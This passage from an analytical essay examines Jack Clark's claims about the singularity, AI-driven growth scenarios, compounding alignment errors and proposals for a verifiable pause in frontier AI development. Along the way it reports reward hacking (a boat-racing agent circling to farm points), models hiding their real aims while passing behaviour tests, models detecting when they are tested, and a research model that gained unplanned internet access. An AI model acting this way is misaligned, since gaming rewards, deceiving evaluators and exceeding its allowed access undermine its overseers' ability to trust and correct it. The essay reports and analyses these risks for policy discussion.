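He stated the last of these predictions without the 60 percent probability he had given a similar one earlier that month. The first date has passed, but "highly relevant" is too vague to score. The Nobel prediction might take decades to settle, because the committees often wait that long to award a prize. The predictions about companies and robots will be easier to check.

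Clark added that if recursive self-improvement happened, anything he predicted would sound crazy. One of his examples was a world in which everything that used to take ten years takes one. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to speed up at least 90 percent of every such process, and more than that unless it did its part instantly. This could happen in software but not in everything, as shown by the examples of drugs and elections in the report he published with Favaro a few weeks later.

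### The singularity, as Clark defines it

On October 17, 2026, Clark told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers at the IMF meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. He said they should expect all of science, not only AI, to speed up in the coming years. In the text of the speech, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he quotes the writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would drive rapid progress. Vinge thought this progress would probably include creating even more intelligent entities, on ever shorter timescales, an idea close to recursive self-improvement.

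Clark's own definition is less demanding, since progress only has to happen faster than people can understand it. That doesn't require recursive self-improvement. It could happen if AI systems produced huge numbers of proofs and drug candidates while people still designed every new AI system. Most of the evidence in the speech is about AI contributing to scientific and mathematical research. Clark cited its contributions to longstanding mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that can operate laboratory equipment remotely.

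These are real signs that science is changing. Scientists already couldn't read everything published in their fields, and AI is making that worse. But Clark doesn't say how far behind people have to fall before the singularity counts as having started. Without a threshold or a measure of scientific progress, it's hard to tell whether he is right. His claim is also much weaker than many listeners would assume, because people often use "singularity" to mean runaway self-improvement.

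### The $44 trillion scenario

Clark also gave the IMF audience a number. According to The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026), he cited Anthropic modeling in which US output rises from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, and conceded that this sounded "very outlandish". The newspaper called it nearly a doubling, but it's an increase of about 47 percent. It also called the figure a forecast. It actually comes from the most extreme of three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, who say that the scenarios aren't predictions and give them no probabilities. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* translates the results into dollars at 2025 prices:

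| Scenario | Share of work done with AI in 2030 | US GDP at the start of 2030 | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | $34.1 trillion | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | $36.3 trillion | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | $44.4 trillion | 15.4% |

The model's base year is 2024, but its three scenarios diverge from a common estimate of AI use in mid-2026. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows 40 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. That averages about 10 percent a year, with the fastest growth at the end. Clark's bull case in 2025 was half that rate, and he was talking about 2035. The substantial scenario is now closer to his old bull case.

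The extreme scenario requires AI use to spread very fast. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could help with 14 percent of work in mid-2026 and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. The share of all work done with AI has to rise more than twentyfold in three and a half years, to 30 percent. AI also has to more than double productivity on that work, do 90 percent of it without a person, and create no new tasks for people. Anthropic says this would likely require recursively self-improving AI and quick adoption. Clark's GDP figure therefore probably depends on recursive self-improvement, even though his singularity doesn't. Some of the economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment.

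The scenario also gives little support to Clark's claim about science. He told the audience that growth on this scale would imply new industries and inventions, but in the model, nearly all of that growth comes from AI doing existing kinds of work more productively and from the extra investment this attracts. Faster research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, since they leave out some of the ways research and automation could reinforce each other. If those effects are large, growth could be faster than in the extreme scenario for the same spread of AI, but the $44 trillion figure isn't evidence that they are.

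## What Clark wants governments and companies to do

Clark wants governments and AI companies to act before AI systems can train their own successors, because today's alignment methods may fail at that point. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Clark had run into this difficulty by 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. Clark recalled at The Curve that the boat never finished the race. Because the program was rewarded for points, the boat kept circling back to hit a high-scoring barrel, bouncing off walls and setting itself on fire along the way.

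In the May essay, Clark gave reasons to expect more trouble from smarter systems. Training can still accidentally reward cheating when the best way to pass a test is to exploit a flaw in it. A model could also score well on tests of its behavior while hiding its real aims, and Clark says models already detect when they are being tested. Such problems may become harder to spot as models become much smarter than their supervisors.

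### How small errors add up

Clark also gave the example of an alignment method that is 99.9 percent accurate each time an AI system builds a successor. The chance of getting through *n* generations without an error is then 0.999 to the power *n*, which is 95.1 percent after 50 generations and 60.6 percent after 500 (Clark wrote 60.5).

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If people or other AI systems fixed nine errors in ten, only 0.01 percent of generations would pass on an error, and the chance that none of 500 generations did so would be about 95 percent. Five hundred generations would also take more than 40 years at one a month.

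In another way, the example is too optimistic, because it keeps the error rate constant. Clark argues that supervision gets harder as systems get smarter, which suggests that the rate would rise. If it started at 0.1 percent and doubled every generation, the chance that all ten generations would be clean would be about 28 percent. A lot therefore depends on whether the checking improves as fast as the systems do. AI would probably do much of that checking, and a system that had inherited an error might not recognize it.

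Favaro and Clark say in Anthropic's June report that they are least certain about this part of the future. The rare misalignment in today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Or well-aligned models could discover better alignment methods than people have, and might be wise enough to stop development if they couldn't find any.

### From disclosure to restraint

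At The Curve in October 2025, Clark mainly asked for disclosure. He urged people to force AI companies to publish what they know, such as economic data for those worried about jobs and details of misaligned behavior for those worried about control. He also told his audience of AI insiders to spend less time promoting their own theories of how AI might go wrong and more time listening to labor groups, religious leaders and others outside the field. He expected a crisis eventually, and thought a public crisis would let policymakers act much more ambitiously. He wanted companies to start disclosing this information before then.

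By May 2026 Clark was leading The Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. When Anthropic launched the institute, it asked who should be told if recursive self-improvement began. In its research agenda, the institute set out to find ways to measure the overall speed of AI research, so that a sudden rise could serve as an early warning (Anthropic, 2026). It also wants to design a "fire drill" to test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments in an intelligence explosion, and to learn where people could intervene to slow one and whether governments or companies should hold that power.

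These research questions commit Anthropic to very little. The company did promise to publish more about how AI was speeding up its own work, and it partly kept that promise with the June report, which gave figures on code and staff productivity. The agenda also raises the idea of a crisis hotline like the one between Washington and Moscow, possibly connecting companies as well as states. Clark told Axios that during the Cold War, rival nations had found ways to talk about a technology that threatened everyone, and that they would have to do so again.

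The same month, in *Import AI 456*, Clark (2026) wrote about "radical optionality", an approach proposed by researchers with the Institute for Law & AI. He summed it up as governments investing now in tools they might need in a future crisis. The original essay, *Radical Optionality*, recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while governments build the information and legal authority to regulate well later. According to the essay, strict precaution could drive AI development to places with less oversight, and it offers little guidance on what to regulate while the risks are so uncertain. Amodei has described Anthropic's earlier lobbying in similar terms, as an attempt to preserve options before AI's most radical effects had appeared. The weakness of this approach is that clear evidence might come only once AI is improving very quickly, so governments would need powers they could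 use within weeks.

In June Clark was still asking only for the ability to slow down. He told the BBC's Newsnight that the AI industry has "a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", as quoted in GMX's *Anthropic co-founder warns about dangers of AI progressing too far*. He compared AI to the 20th-century oil boom, which eventually required sensible policies to keep the public's confidence, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s Jack Clark calls for ability to slow down AI progression* (2026).

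By October, Clark wanted developers to go slower. In the IMF speech, he called for "unusual and serious rules" for AI and the companies building it, and said the world would need to develop the technology slowly and deliberately. He said AI systems shouldn't do biology or AI research unattended. He wanted the strictest human oversight for biology. For AI research, he said companies such as Anthropic would have to decide how much oversight to apply, and would probably need rules too, because otherwise people could lose control of the technology.

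He didn't say what the rules should be or who should enforce them. He also urged governments to build much more electricity capacity, data centers, laboratories and robots, so that they could turn AI's discoveries into medicines and other benefits. These two requests somewhat conflict, because many of the chips that run today's models can also help train stronger ones. To get the benefits while slowing the development of stronger models, governments would need a way to know what companies are using their chips for.

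### A slowdown that rivals could check

Favaro and Clark made the most concrete proposal in Anthropic's June report. They didn't call for an immediate pause, but wanted the world to have the option of a verified slowdown, in which developers slow down or stop and each can check that the others have done so. This would give society and alignment research more time to catch up.

A pause would have to include several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, all stopping under the same conditions. Fortune stressed this requirement. Even then, Favaro and Clark "expect" that Anthropic would join but do not promise it.

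They say a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they don't propose answers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, describes a slowdown that would start if models began building their own successors. That might be too late, since progress could already be very fast by then. The slowdown could instead start once AI had sped up research by an agreed amount. But Anthropic can't yet measure that speedup well even for its own staff, so the institute would first have to get much better at measuring it.

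Checking compliance would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. A missile silo is a fixed structure with one purpose, but a data center that trains frontier models can look much like one that serves customers, and the same equipment can do both. Favaro and Clark also point out that a developer who secretly continued while everyone else paused could take the lead, so every developer has a strong reason to cheat. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can build systems for checking on each other. But such systems took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark don't think the world has that long.

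Hiding a training run may also get easier. In *Import AI 480*, Clark described how the startup Core Automation trained a model with about 32 billion parameters on two clusters roughly 9,000 miles apart, one in the United States and one in Asia. The clusters had a total of 320 chips, compared with the roughly 10,500 that Reflection used for part of Beam's training, so the run was far below frontier scale. But if the method works at larger sizes, inspectors who look only for very large sites could miss a run spread across many smaller ones.

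The checks wouldn't have to be perfect, because a cheater's lead would depend on how quickly the others noticed. If they discovered a secret run after a month and restarted their own, the cheater would be about a month ahead. If it took them a year, the cheater's models might have sped up its research so much that nobody could catch up.

Favaro and Clark think one company could pause immediately but wouldn't achieve much. A pause like that would change which company was leading without getting governments and other developers to deliberate about what to do next.

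OpenAI has since paused some of its work twice without waiting for its rivals. In August 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These pauses were too short to show whether a company that stops alone falls behind. They suggest that Favaro and Clark underrate unilateral pauses a little, because a company can use one to address a problem in its own systems even if nobody else stops.

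### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

On July 28, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Clark also signed, and Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

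The Decoder pointed out that the letter doesn't call for a pause and that its signatories disagree with one another. Leaving out a pause probably helped the letter attract so many signatories, since people can agree that a brake should exist without agreeing on when to use it.

In *Import AI 467*, Clark wrote that dealing with recursive self-improvement requires solving "a giant collective action problem". Developers might all be better off if everyone slowed down, but each loses ground by slowing down alone. He also went further than the letter, suggesting that some levels of intelligence might be too dangerous to reach for now. In September, he still described the problem as one of collective action in an NPR interview, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026). That month, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws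 wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei has made more specific proposals than Clark. According to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026), his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had three steps but committed Anthropic only to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two steps were requests to the rest of the industry.

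In November, in the second part of that essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The wait would matter most if AI systems were already improving each other quickly. If a company needs a year to develop each model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 16 to 25 percent to that time. If AI systems could develop a model in 30 days, the same wait would make each generation take three to four times as long. The law would need to define "much stronger" carefully, though, or a developer could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

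Clark in his IMF speech and Amodei in his plan both call for rules, but Clark didn't propose a waiting period or a government veto over training. The June proposal also depends on developers in several countries, while one government could adopt Amodei's law for the companies under its control.

### Who would gain from slowing down

In October 2025, the month of the Curve speech, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that would protect it from competitors. He made the same charge against Amodei's plan in late 2026. Such rules could protect Anthropic, since a large company can more easily afford evaluators and compliance staff, and a pause might keep whoever was ahead in the lead. But rules that cover only frontier developers would not apply to most startups, and a government veto over training could badly hurt Anthropic's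 business. Whether Sacks is right about a particular law depends mostly on which companies it covers and who decides when they may proceed.

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safety and regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors. A company might make such a donation because it sincerely wants regulation or because it hopes to benefit from it.

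A related objection is that Anthropic builds the technology it warns about and profits from the publicity. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause* reports that critics called the June proposal cover for the company's planned share sale. The conflict of interest has grown since Anthropic listed its stock in November, because claims about how powerful its models are can now affect the share price.

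The best evidence that the worry is sincere comes from people inside the companies. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes conversations with dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI who sounded increasingly concerned. The reporters admitted that nobody outside the companies could validate the warnings. Sincere people can still be wrong, or favor policies that happen to benefit them. Independent evaluators would help more than insiders' accounts, provided companies redact less than Anthropic did from METR's October assessment.

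Other critics think Clark asks for too little. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. More than 50,000 people had signed its statement by the time the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described it. The prohibition would end only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely. That is a clearer condition for lifting a ban than anything in the June report, though the statement doesn't say how to enforce a ban.

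At Oxford, Clark joked that Claude helps him manage the stress of co-founding a company whose work could end humanity, according to softanimalsiyer's *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford*. Some of his colleagues have quit. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI, saying both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, PBS (2026) reported. In City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Coxon says Anthropic understands the stakes but believes no one else will act responsibly.

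Favaro and Clark would reply that stopping alone just puts someone else in front. That may be true, but every leading developer can say the same, and if they all act on it, nobody stops. Critics can also fairly say that Anthropic's commitments are weaker than its warnings. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei has denied that the company engages in "safety theater" while admitting that it is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". His November plan narrows the gap between commitments and warnings, since it would give the government power over Anthropic's own training, but it binds nobody unless it becomes law.

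Another risk is that a slowdown only lets the least cautious developers catch up, which Favaro and Clark accept could leave everyone less safe. The risk is greater for Amodei's plan if just one country adopts it, because a developer with a six-month lead could lose half of it in one 90-day wait and the rest in another. But this is a weak argument against the work Clark and the letter's signatories want to start now, because governments can develop ways to check on training runs without any company slowing down first.
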